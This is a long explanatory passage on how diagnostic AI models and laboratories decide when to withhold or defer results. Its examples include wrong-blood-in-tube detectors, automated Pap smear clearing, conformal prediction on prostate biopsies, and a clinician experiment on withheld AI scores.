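Estimates of how often specimens are mislabelled vary widely. *Identification errors in pathology and laboratory medicine* (2004) gives a patient identification error rate of 1 in 2,000 for transfusion specimens and about 1 in 100 for general laboratory specimens. In a pilot study, *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* (2024), researchers compared the blood groups of tubes labelled with the same patient's name. They found 3.17 mismatches per 1,000, while the laboratory had identified only 1.15 mislabelled samples per 1,000 in the same period. Two people often share a blood group, so this method misses some swaps.

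Unlike the delta check, machine learning models compare several tests at once with the patient's previous results. This works best with values that stay stable in one person but differ between people. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) started with 799,721 samples from a German hospital, paired each patient's consecutive blood counts, and created artificial mix-ups by swapping samples taken on the same ward within 24 hours. Average red cell size and the variation in that size were the most useful values. A model using these two values and hemoglobin classified 90% of pairs correctly, and using all nine values raised this only to 94%.

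Most of the swaps the model missed were between patients with similar blood results. Raising the confidence threshold won't catch these, because the two samples look as if they came from one person.

In a comparison described by Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024) in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control*, 50 laboratory professionals judged sets of six chemistry results, half of them swapped. They were right 78% of the time, while a neural network was right 92% of the time. A model's performance can change between sites. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that models for tumour markers, trained and internally tested on 397,751 results, beat conventional checks on 215,339 results from three other laboratories, but the size of the improvement varied by marker and laboratory.

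The most informative study tested a model in routine use. In *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of "Wrong Blood…"* (2023), Farrell and colleagues applied the model to 38,187 blood counts that had already passed a public hospital's checks. Each week for 22 weeks, they took the five samples that the model ranked as most suspicious and tested their blood group and other red cell markers. Of these 110 samples, 12 (10.9%) were mislabelled. The threshold was the number of samples that staff could investigate. Doing about nine investigations to find one mislabelled tube seems easy to justify.

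### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 tube in 2,000 is mislabelled, and a detector catches 90% of mislabelled tubes (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of correctly labelled ones (its specificity). Among 200,000 tubes, 100 are mislabelled and the detector catches 90. It also raises 1,999 false alarms, 1% of the remaining 199,900 tubes. Only 90 of the 2,089 alarms, or 4%, are true. With a specificity of 99.99%, the detector would raise 20 false alarms, and 82% of its alarms would be true.

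The share of alarms that are true is the positive predictive value. In general,

predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of tubes that are mislabelled. The next table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and varies the other two quantities.

| Specificity | 1 in 3,500 mislabelled | 1 in 2,000 mislabelled | 3.17 in 1,000 mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
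| 99% | 3% | 4% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 31% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 72% | 82% | 97% |

Plausible rates of mislabelling vary enough that the choice among them can determine whether a detector looks useful. Sürmeli and colleagues assumed that 1 tube in 200 was mislabelled. At that rate, their nine-value model had a positive predictive value of 17% with a threshold that caught 80% of swaps. At 1 in 2,000, the same threshold would give about 2%.

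In a study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, Graham and colleagues trained their model on data in which half of the samples were swapped, then tested it on data in which swaps were rare. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that, depending on the threshold, its predictive value ranged from 0.01 to 0.67 for blood counts that separate the types of white cell, and from 0.01 to 0.75 for those that don't. Overall accuracy can be high at either end of these ranges.

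To choose a threshold, the researchers asked clinicians what share of alarms would have to be true. The answer was about 20%, Graham and Master (2025) explain in an interview about *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood…*. If 1 tube in 2,000 is mislabelled and sensitivity is 90%, meeting that standard requires a specificity of about 99.8%.

The clinicians' 20% is a limit on false alarms, and it is much higher than the threshold Chow's rule would give. If a needless redraw does 5 units of harm and a result from the wrong patient does 500, the laboratory should hold any tube with more than a 1% chance of being mislabelled. But Chow's rule assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. Doctors who find that most alarms are false may start to ignore the true ones too, so the 20% figure may protect patients better.

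Setting a maximum selective risk would not help. If 1 tube in 2,000 is mislabelled, a laboratory that releases every result has a selective risk of 0.05% from mislabelling. This already meets the strictest requirement considered for estimated blood values, 99.9% accuracy, without any detector.

After the Philadelphia hospital began scanning barcodes on the patient and the tube when drawing blood, the model predicted fewer mislabelled tubes. Graham and Master take the drop as evidence that the model detects real errors. But as mislabelling becomes rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. If scanning cut the rate of mislabelling from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000, the predictive value at 99.99% specificity would fall from 82% to 31%.

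### Declining unfamiliar samples

A laboratory can also have a model decline any sample that is too unlike the model's training data, whatever the cause. The simplest such check sets a permitted range for each test result. *Assessing Model Applicability*, an online tutorial, also describes checks that consider all the results together.

One of them uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a sample lies from the average while allowing for the way results normally vary together. For two tests with a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

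D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances of the two results from their averages, in SDs. Suppose that sodium and chloride have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 SDs above average, D² is 2.5, which is unremarkable. If sodium is 1.5 SDs below average and chloride 1.5 SDs above, D² is 22.5. Each result is still within an ordinary range, so separate limits would pass both samples.

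The tutorial sets the cut-off at the 99.9th percentile of the training data. For two normally distributed tests, that is a D² of about 13.8, so the second sample fails. The tutorial's code passes the covariance matrix to R's distance function as if it were already inverted, so anyone who copies the code will get different distances. For many closely related tests, the tutorial recommends principal component analysis instead, which first combines them into a few measures.

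Its example of a sample to decline has a sodium of 83 mmol/L, a calcium of 5 mg/dL and a glucose of 1,500 mg/dL, which looks like blood heavily diluted with dextrose solution. Range limits would also catch this sample. Mild contamination is harder to detect, because a calcium of 8.1 and a potassium of 3.6 are common in sick patients. A mislabelled tube from a healthy person will pass any check based only on the current sample.

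The checks also stop some correct results. Lorde and colleagues describe how Rosenbaum and Baron ran a mislabelling detector on live chemistry results and reviewed the records of 23 flagged patients. For most of them, the flag had a medical explanation, such as dialysis. Very ill patients have unusual blood, and their doctors may have the greatest need for a quick answer.

With a cut-off at the 99.9th percentile, the check declines about 1 in 1,000 samples that resemble the training data, whether the model's answers would have been right or wrong. The percentile is therefore not an error rate, and neither is the 10% cap on "Don't Know" answers in the smartwatch study. The training data can also contain the fault the check is meant to catch. If 2% of past blood counts are contaminated, a cut-off that excludes the most extreme 0.1% leaves nearly all of them in the data that defines normal blood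 for the model.

### Rejection criteria and quality indicators

The CLIA regulations require laboratories to have written policies for labelling specimens and for rejecting unacceptable ones, but let each laboratory set the detailed criteria. These are usually yes-or-no rules, such as rejecting a tube with no patient identification number. They don't require a probability or threshold, and they work well for faults that staff can see.

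NHS Blood and Transplant's *2022 audit of blood sample collection report* (2022) states that 179 UK sites rejected 23,584 samples, or 4.4%, in one month and reported 92 cases of wrong blood in tube. Sites with electronic labelling had half as many mislabelled samples but no fewer cases of wrong blood in tube; a printed label can be complete and legible but name the wrong person.

Shean and colleagues found no consensus on when a laboratory should cancel a result because of contamination. They suggest using allowable error to judge how much contamination matters where no better evidence exists. Drawing another sample is also a bigger burden for an infant or someone having cancer treatment than for most adults. At the St. Louis hospital, a technologist who suspects contamination calls the clinician, and the laboratory suppresses the results if the clinician agrees. Neither the technologist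 nor the clinician has a stated probability of contamination at which to act.

Laboratories use quality indicators to track and compare how often particular mistakes occur. PSNet's *Right patient wrong sample* describes voluntary programs from the College of American Pathologists that publish benchmark error rates for many steps in testing. One such program, reported in *Identification errors involving clinical laboratories* (2006), collected identification errors from 120 institutions over five weeks. These benchmarks come closer than accuracy limits to setting an acceptable frequency of error, but they reflect the rates other laboratories report, and nobody has to show that patients can tolerate those rates.

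The reports also include only the errors that someone found. An international working group's figures show contamination in 0.01% of samples, while Maucione and colleagues' models flagged about 200 times that share of inpatient blood counts. If a laboratory replaced its usual checks with the more sensitive chemistry detector and reported every alarm, its reported contamination rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%, even with no increase in contaminated tubes.

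## Cervical smears that a machine may clear without human review

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is used to find abnormal cells that could develop into cancer. A clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory worker called a screener examines them on a slide under a microscope. The screener either finds the abnormal cells or misses them, so there is no measured quantity to which an allowable error could apply. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless allowed a machine to clear some of these slides as negative without anyone looking at them.

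### "Pap mills" and the 1988 rules

In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that laboratories were missing many cervical cancers. Some of these laboratories were cut-rate "Pap mills" that gave screeners incentives to rush. Congress passed CLIA the following year. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) describes cytology, the study of cells under a microscope, as a major focus of the new rules.

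The current regulations, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, allow a screener to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a working day of at least eight hours, or an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a target. A supervisor sets a limit for each screener, based partly on their mistakes, and reassesses it at least every six months. New York's draft standards, in Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), set a maximum of 80 for screeners who read only cervical slides.

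A second qualified person must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative before the laboratory reports those results. Staff pick the cases at random but must include some patients at higher than average risk. If a patient turns out to have a high-grade lesion (a serious precancerous change) or cancer, the laboratory must review any of her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has.

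Random rescreening catches few mistakes. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 slides are abnormal, and that screeners find 400 of them and raise no false alarms. The 9,600 slides they call negative include the 100 abnormal slides they missed. A random tenth of those 9,600 contains about 10 of the missed slides, and a second reader as good as the first finds 8. The laboratory's sensitivity rises from 80% to 81.6%.

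Rescreening is more useful for spotting a careless screener. Laboratories must count the negative results that a second reader overturns each year and compare each screener with the laboratory as a whole. But the regulations set no maximum for missed lesions.

### From second reader to first

NeoPath's AutoPap machine started as a quality check on human screening. The FDA approved the AutoPap 300 QC in September 1995, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. NeoPath then had to ask twice for permission to use the machine as the first reader, according to Clinica's *Machine vision proposed for primary Pap screening*. An FDA panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The agency approved the new use on 5 May 1998.

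Under the approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, AutoPap may mark up to 25% of the slides it processes successfully as needing no further review, and it must select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated "high risk".

Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011), in *MAVARIC*, describe how its successor, FocalPoint, works:

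1. The machine scans each slide and scores how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. Slides with technical problems go to staff.
2. It marks the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25%, for no further review. The laboratory can report these as negative and file them away.
3. It sorts the rest into five groups, from most to least suspicious.
4. A motorised microscope takes the screener to ten marked places on each remaining slide. If any of them looks abnormal, the screener examines the whole slide.

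The machine has only one answer, "negative", and defers every other slide to a person, so its coverage is at most 25%.

The ranking also guides the second review. When a screener finds nothing on a slide that the machine ranked as highly suspicious, another person checks it. This should catch more mistakes than checking slides at random. Kitchener and colleagues cite a manufacturer-sponsored study of 1,275 slides in which the most suspicious of the five groups contained 58% of the slides with high-grade lesions or cancer. The advantage may be smaller for the abnormal slides that screeners miss, since a slide with few abnormal cells is hard for both the screener and the machine.

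### What the trials found

The approval trial included more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that AutoPap was more accurate overall than existing practice, with fewer false negatives and false positives. *The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998), the paper on the trial, describes the machine as doing both primary screening and quality control. When a comparison covers both functions together, better rescreening can make up for disease missed on the cleared slides, so the overall result doesn't establish that clearing slides is safe.

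Later studies examined the cleared slides. In one that Kitchener and colleagues summarise, AutoPap cleared 986 of 6,000 slides, and 11 of those (1.1%) were not normal. In another, staff took a quick second look at 24,503 cleared slides and found 31 with suspected lesions. An estimated 99.99% of the cleared slides in that study were truly negative, but only about half of the women asked to have a repeat smear had one.

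MAVARIC, a publicly funded randomised trial in Manchester, was much larger, with samples from 72,837 women. Screeners read 24,566 slides only by hand and the other 48,271 both by hand and with the help of a machine. The machine was either FocalPoint or a rival, the ThinPrep Imaging System, which guides the screener to 22 places on the slide but can't clear any slides. The main outcome was the detection of CIN2+, which means cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

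Machine-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading. When abnormal cells were missed, the machine had usually shown them to the screener, who had failed to recognise them. Screeners read 60–80% more slides per day with the machines but found the work more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation.

They were more positive about letting the machine clear slides. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides for no further review, and those slides accounted for 3.1% of the CIN2+ that the trial detected. The trial had added some samples from women already attending specialist clinics. Among routine screening samples alone, the share was below 1%.

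About 1.5% of the women in the group with two readings had CIN2+. If the same rate applies to the FocalPoint slides, about 1 in 470 cleared slides came from a woman with CIN2+, compared with 1 in 54 of the slides that the machine passed to a screener. The true risk is probably somewhat higher, because women whose slides looked normal in both readings were not referred for further examination, so the trial may have missed some disease.

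### A share of slides instead of an error rate

The FDA's 25% is a limit on coverage. The selective risk that results from it depends on how common the disease is:

selective risk = p × m / c

Here p is the share of slides that come from women with disease, m is the share of those slides that the machine clears, and c is the share of all slides that it clears. The table uses MAVARIC's figures for m (3.1%) and c (22%) and varies p.

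| Women with CIN2+ | Cases per 10,000 slides | Cases among the 2,200 cleared | Risk per cleared slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 0.9 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1.5% | 150 | 4.7 | 1 in 470 |
| 5% | 500 | 15.5 | 1 in 140 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 62 | 1 in 35 |

With the same machine and the same share of slides cleared, the risk varies almost 70-fold. The table also understates the risk of clearing a fixed share when disease is common. If more of the slides are abnormal, there are fewer normal ones to make up the 2,200 that the machine clears, so it clears more suspicious slides and m rises.

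England began vaccinating girls in 2008 against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. As vaccinated women reach screening age, the prevalence of abnormal slides will fall, and a machine could clear more than 25% of slides at the same risk. Prevalence rises if a screening programme tests for HPV first and examines cells only from women who have the virus. The ban on high-risk slides offers some protection when prevalence rises, but it lets the laboratory decide which slides are high risk and doesn't specify a prevalence.

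A fixed share still has two advantages. A laboratory can check it every day by counting slides, whereas measuring the selective risk requires biopsies and years of follow-up. It also limits the damage from a bad model. If the machine ranked slides no better than chance, it would clear about 25% of the disease along with 25% of the slides. A threshold based on the model's stated probability of error sets no such limit, so an overconfident model could clear nearly every slide. The FDA capped how often AutoPap could answer, whereas in the smartwatch study, the researchers capped how often their diabetes model could decline. Capping answers is safer when a wrong answer does more harm than a referral.

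MAVARIC also provides something close to the costs that Chow's rule requires. Clearing slides by machine saved money, and having people read them all would be better value only if the health service were willing to pay £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ found. A regulator could use such a price to decide how many slides a machine should clear. Kitchener and colleagues published the figure more than a decade after the 25% limit was set.

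### Better than which laboratory?

The approval trial compared AutoPap with current practice, and the FDA has used a similar benchmark for newer systems. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a Hologic system that scans the whole slide and uses a neural network to select suspicious cells. The screener sees them in a gallery of 30 main images, with more available on request. The system can't clear a slide. Users must view the entire gallery before interpreting it, and they must examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are still uncertain.

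Hologic tested Genius on 1,994 slides at four US laboratories. Three teams at each laboratory read that laboratory's slides with a microscope and later with Genius. An expert panel's diagnosis was the reference standard. The table gives the share of readings that correctly identified a high-grade lesion or cancer.

| Laboratory | Microscope | Genius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% |
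| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| **All four** | **74.0%** | **81.5%** |

Genius added 64 correct readings out of 858, but 60 of those came from laboratory 3, which had by far the worst results with a microscope. The other three laboratories together gained only four, because laboratory 2, the best of them, got ten percentage points worse. Specificity fell from 97.2% to 94.8% overall. The comparison may also slightly favour Genius, because the teams always used it last, after reading the same slides twice by other methods.

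In its guidance on cervical cytology devices, the FDA acknowledges that observers and laboratories interpret slides differently and that some subjectivity is unavoidable. A benchmark of current practice therefore protects patients on average, but a device can pass by improving results at weak laboratories even if it worsens them at a good one. The benchmark also allows a device the same error rate as the people it is compared with, so a poor machine could have passed if the FDA had tested AutoPap against the Pap mills of 1987.

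The cancer results come from only 32 slides, too few to support firm conclusions. Readers called these slides negative in 4 of 96 readings with Genius and in 1 of 96 with a microscope.

About 1 in 20 negative results with Genius was wrong. However, about 36% of the slides suitable for diagnosis were abnormal, far more than a laboratory normally sees. If only 5% had been abnormal and readers had performed equally well, about 1 in 210 negative results would have been wrong.

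### Who may read the deferred slides

Genius and the ThinPrep Imaging System require a person to review every slide, so AutoPap's 1998 approval to clear slides without human review remains unusual. CLIA doesn't forbid automatic clearing, but it requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for automated screening devices, so in practice the FDA-approved label sets the limit.

Some researchers would let machines clear many more slides. *The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, a Chinese study of 0.7 million women, found that cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI called normal. This suggests that AI could exclude most women with normal smears from human review. But agreement with a cytologist does not prove that a woman has no disease, and even a 0.5% disagreement rate would affect 2,500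 of every 500,000 women cleared.

The United States has made it harder to review digital cytology slides remotely. The CLIA statute requires laboratories to do all cytological screening on the premises of a certified laboratory. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CMS chose not to enforce this rule against people who reviewed digital images remotely. It ended that exemption for cytology on 23 March 2026, according to CAP's *CMS action on remote sign-out raises questions. Here are the answers*. Pathologists may still review other digital images remotely, including biopsies.

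CMS staff told the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP) that the agency had no legal authority to make the exemption permanent (ASCP, *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images*, 2025). ASCP (2026) disputes that reading of the law and has asked CMS to reconsider. The Association for Pathology Informatics and other groups object that no specimen leaves the laboratory when someone views an image remotely. The FDA's summary for Genius even includes a recommended network speed for remote use. According to CAP (2025), laboratories that want to continue remote review need a separate CLIA certificate for each remote location.

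The rule makes each deferred slide more expensive for a laboratory that relied on cytologists elsewhere. Under Chow's rule, a higher cost of deferral justifies a higher risk of error among the slides a machine clears, although a missed cancer does no less harm. A fixed limit of 25% restricts how far a laboratory can accept that higher risk to avoid deferrals, however short of cytologists it is.

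## Prostate biopsies and what doctors do with withheld cases

To diagnose prostate cancer, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue with a needle, and a pathologist looks for cancer cells in each core. The pathologist grades any cancer from 1 (least aggressive) to 5 on the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) scale. No professional body publishes an allowable error for detecting or grading the cancer, so developers of AI models for biopsies have used other figures, mostly based on how often pathologists agree. An experiment with 259 clinicians casts doubt on something else these developers tend to assume, that a doctor handles a case the model declines as well as if there were no model.

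### Agreement in place of accuracy

A cancer grade can usually be compared only with another pathologist's grade, whereas a glucose result can be compared with a reference method. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) compares an AI system with one reference pathologist on two collections of archived biopsies, using a form of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size in grades. Kappa was 0.86 in both collections, but 0.71 and 0.68 among the cores that contained cancer, because benign cores are easy to agree on and raise the overall figure. The system did worst on grade 3 cores, to which it assigned grades from 2 to 5.

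Kappa combines the size and frequency of disagreements in one number. With this weighting, one disagreement of three grades counts as much as nine disagreements of one grade, although the consequences for patients may be very different. Requiring a minimum kappa would therefore limit neither the size of errors nor their frequency.

Many pathology departments also require a second pathologist to confirm certain diagnoses, such as a first diagnosis of cancer, before the report goes out. These second-opinion policies are a kind of deferral rule, but they select cases by type and don't normally limit how often the two pathologists may disagree.

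The most specific number comes from CAP's guideline on digital slides, *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022). Before a laboratory replaces its microscopes with scanned images, the same pathologist should read at least 60 cases both ways, at least two weeks apart. If the two diagnoses agree in fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory should investigate and try to fix the cause.

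That 95% measures how often pathologists agree with their own earlier readings, so someone who makes the same mistakes on glass and on screen scores 100%. Evans and colleagues say that the process is not meant to assess whether diagnoses are correct, that 95% is not a pass mark, and that the guideline doesn't cover automated image analysis. They based the figure on the average agreement of 95.2% in 33 published studies. Like many of the CLIA limits, it reflects what laboratories could already do. Some commenters objected that 5% disagreement was too much if the differences affected treatment.

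Sixty cases are also too few to measure agreement precisely. A laboratory whose true agreement is 95% has about a 35% chance of scoring below 95%, and one whose true agreement is 90% has about a 14% chance of scoring 95% or higher. The guideline does contain a deferral rule. If a laboratory can't resolve the problem with a particular type of case, its pathologists can routinely go back to the glass slide for that type.

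### Conformal prediction on prostate slides

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AI system could identify the biopsies it was likely to get wrong. They took 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men in a Stockholm screening trial, used 6,951 to train the neural networks and kept 837 to set the conformal thresholds. They then tested the system on another 3,059 biopsies from 676 men.

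For each new slide, the system rules out a label ("benign" or "cancer") if the slide fits it less well than nearly all the held-out slides with that label. If one label is left, the system reports it. If both are left, the system flags the slide for a pathologist. It can also rule out both labels, which usually means the slide is unlike anything in the training data.

The table gives the results with one pathologist's diagnosis as the reference. The rare tissue includes benign conditions that look like cancer and unusual cancers that look benign.

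| Task | Confidence level | Errors without conformal prediction | Errors with it | No single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer or benign, 794 ordinary biopsies | 99.9% | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| Cancer or benign, 179 biopsies of rare tissue | 99.9% | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |
| Grade, 354 biopsies with cancer | 67% | 117 (33%) | 98 (28%) | 82 (23%) |
| Grade, the same 354 biopsies | 80% | 117 (33%) | 62 (18%) | 160 (45%) |

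On ordinary biopsies, the system made only one mistake, a missed cancer. Olsson and colleagues compare its 0.1% error rate with the 2% that earlier studies reported for pathologists. But the pathologists' rate covers all the slides they read, while the system's rate excludes the 22% that were hardest for it.

There are also too few held-out cases to guarantee 99.9%. As with estimated blood values, guaranteeing a maximum error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 held-out cases, and only 366 of the held-out slides contained cancer. With 366, the lowest maximum that can be guaranteed is about 1 missed cancer in 367, or 0.27%. The result, 1 missed cancer in 354, is consistent with that weaker guarantee.

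For grading, Olsson and colleagues set the confidence level at 67% because an expert panel had earlier defined a consensus grade as one that at least two-thirds of its members chose. Of all the models in this field, theirs comes closest to taking its threshold from a professional standard. However, the panel's figure describes agreement among experts on one slide, while a 67% confidence level allows the system to leave out the correct grade on one slide in three.

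It did not limit errors well. Of the 272 biopsies that received either a wrong answer or the correct single grade, 98 (36%) received a wrong answer, compared with 33% when the system graded every biopsy. Some of those 98 answers may have listed two grades, neither of them correct. For grade 1, the most common grade, the error rate rose from 15% to 28%. The researchers then raised the confidence level to 85% for grade 1 alone, which reduced total errors from 98 to 70. They chose grade 1 because the system was already good at identifying it and could meet a higher confidence level without listing too many grades, not because mistakes about grade 1 do more harm.

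### New scanners and rare tissue

Olsson and colleagues also trained a version of the system on images from one make of scanner and ran it on 449 slides scanned with another. The error rate exceeded the chosen maximum at every confidence level. It stayed within the limit on images of the same slides from the first scanner, so the change of scanner caused the extra errors, not differences between patients. The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory and 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway.

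Conformal prediction therefore didn't protect individual patients from a new scanner, but it made the problem easy to detect. A statistical test comparing the new results with the held-out ones needed 49 slides to detect the change of scanner, and 10 and 12 slides for the two outside laboratories. A laboratory could run such a test before using the system on patients.

The pattern was different for rare tissue, where the system flagged 80% of biopsies as doubtful. The 2% error rate in the table is a share of all 179 biopsies, but the system gave a single answer for only 36. Three of those answers were wrong, so its selective risk was 8%, about fifty times as high as on ordinary biopsies. It correctly cleared none of the 108 benign samples, flagging 106 and calling the other two cancer.

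### How newer pathology models decline

Some recent models defer a fixed share of cases. In *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage*, Xu, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimate the percentage of lung cancer cells that carry the protein PD-L1, which helps doctors decide whether to give immunotherapy. Fifteen models score each slide, and the system refers the 15% of slides on which their scores vary most. On 114 slides the models hadn't seen in training, the average error was 7.0 percentage points. The errors of three pathologists, each compared with the other two, ranged from 4.2 to 8.3 points. That range stands in for an allowable error, and the 15% referral rate determines the coverage, but nobody set a maximum for the errors on the remaining slides.

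Xu and colleagues also flag a score near the treatment cut-offs of 1% and 50% when the fifteen models' scores fall on both sides of a cut-off. An error of 7 percentage points could change the treatment at a score of 48% but matters little at 80%. Flagging these scores resembles the advice to confirm a rapid HbA1c result near 6.5%.

Another approach is to tolerate no errors in a test set. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) simulates the use of a model during surgery, when a pathologist has to examine frozen tissue quickly. The researchers set the threshold so that the model would clear as many slides as possible without missing a cancer in their own test set, which in effect put it just below the score of the least suspicious cancer. They then applied it unchanged to slides from elsewhere. If new patients resemble the test set, the next cancer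 has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring lower still and being missed, where n is the number of cancers in the set. With 200 cancers, that chance is about 1 in 201.

*PathoJev* (2026) tests a model that answers questions about pathology images. On one benchmark, it got 93.2% right when it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. On two other benchmarks, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 14 and 18 percentage points, so a hospital couldn't set the abstention threshold from stated confidence alone.

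A model can also list several diagnoses instead of withholding its answer. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of conformal prediction for cancer classification, when the model's top answer was wrong, the list still contained the right one for 79.7% of samples. For the other 20.3%, a doctor would see a list without the correct diagnosis. The 79.7% means little without the length of the lists, because a list of every possible diagnosis would always contain the right one. For one breast cancer patient, the list showed that the model couldn't determine the status of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, and that the tumour needed another test.

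*CLASP* (2026) describes a model that drafts pathology reports and needs no confidence threshold for one type of finding. Pathologists determine a breast tumour's receptor status with special antibody stains, not from the ordinary stained slide that the model sees, so the software deletes every sentence it recognises as being about receptor status, however confident the model is. Pathologists can set this rule from professional knowledge alone because they know the ordinary slide doesn't show receptor status. They can't set a rule for grade the same way, because the slide does show grade, though not always clearly.

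### Showing a doubtful answer with a warning

A hospital could show doctors the model's uncertain answers and label them as uncertain. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* with eight French pathologists, who each read 115 larynx biopsies with and without AI. When they used AI, they saw its diagnosis and a confidence score marked "high" or "low".

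The pathologists found 89% of invasive cancers with the AI and 83% without it. But they missed a cancer in 35 of 312 assisted readings, and in 19 of those the AI was wrong too. The 19 readings involved only six slides, all marked as low confidence. In five readings, the pathologist had recognised the cancer when working without AI. Less experienced pathologists were more likely to accept badly wrong answers.

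The pathologists also agreed with each other more when they used the AI, with an average kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.62 without it. Some of this increase could come from pathologists following the same wrong answers from the AI, which a hospital would count as an improvement if it used agreement as its standard.

These results seem to favour hiding doubtful answers altogether. In most studies of abstention, researchers assume that when an answer is hidden, the doctor does as well as without AI. For example, when Olsson and colleagues estimated how their system would perform together with a pathologist, they assumed expert-level accuracy on every flagged slide.

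### What clinicians did when the AI declined

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). Nearly all practised hospital medicine. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants and nurse practitioners. They worked online on written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe properly.

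Such a patient may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), several of these or none. For each case, the clinicians read the history, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, and estimated how likely each disease was. They then chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the correct diagnoses.

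Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a separate score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and the other 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them. Before starting, the second group had to confirm that the message could appear whether or not the AI had predicted that the patient had the disease.

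The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They hid 28 of the 135 scores, including some correct ones (about one in ten of those hidden) to imitate an imperfect system. A real system would have to predict which scores were wrong without the diagnoses, and would do worse.

The table covers decisions about those 28 combinations of patient and disease.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
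|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, as a share of patients who didn't need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, as a share of patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding a misleading score reversed less than half of the loss in accuracy. It returned unnecessary treatment to its rate without AI but did not reduce missed treatment. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55% and missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but neither change was significant. Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before the study, so the treatment result needs confirmation.

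The AI improved treatment decisions where it was mostly right. Clinicians made 76% of decisions correctly without it, 81% when they saw all its scores, and 83% in the group for which it hid the misleading ones.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the visible scores may have made the other diseases come to mind more easily. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and shows no score for pneumonia, a doctor may treat the heart failure and stop there. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI declined.

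Experience with AI may reduce the effect. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice but by only 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The setting limits how far the results apply. The clinicians were answering an online survey for a $50 gift card and risked nothing by missing a pneumonia. Someone who used the tool every day would also probably learn what the message means. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones, although accuracy improved on the later cases where the AI was right.

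The results may also apply less to biopsies, because a model that declines a whole slide leaves no other answers on the screen to distract the pathologist. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation study in which people saw either all of the AI's input or none, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong answers. But a prostate biopsy usually produces ten or more cores. If a model graded eleven as benign and declined the twelfth, the pathologist would be in much the same position as the clinicians in the experiment.

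### Total error of the model and the doctor

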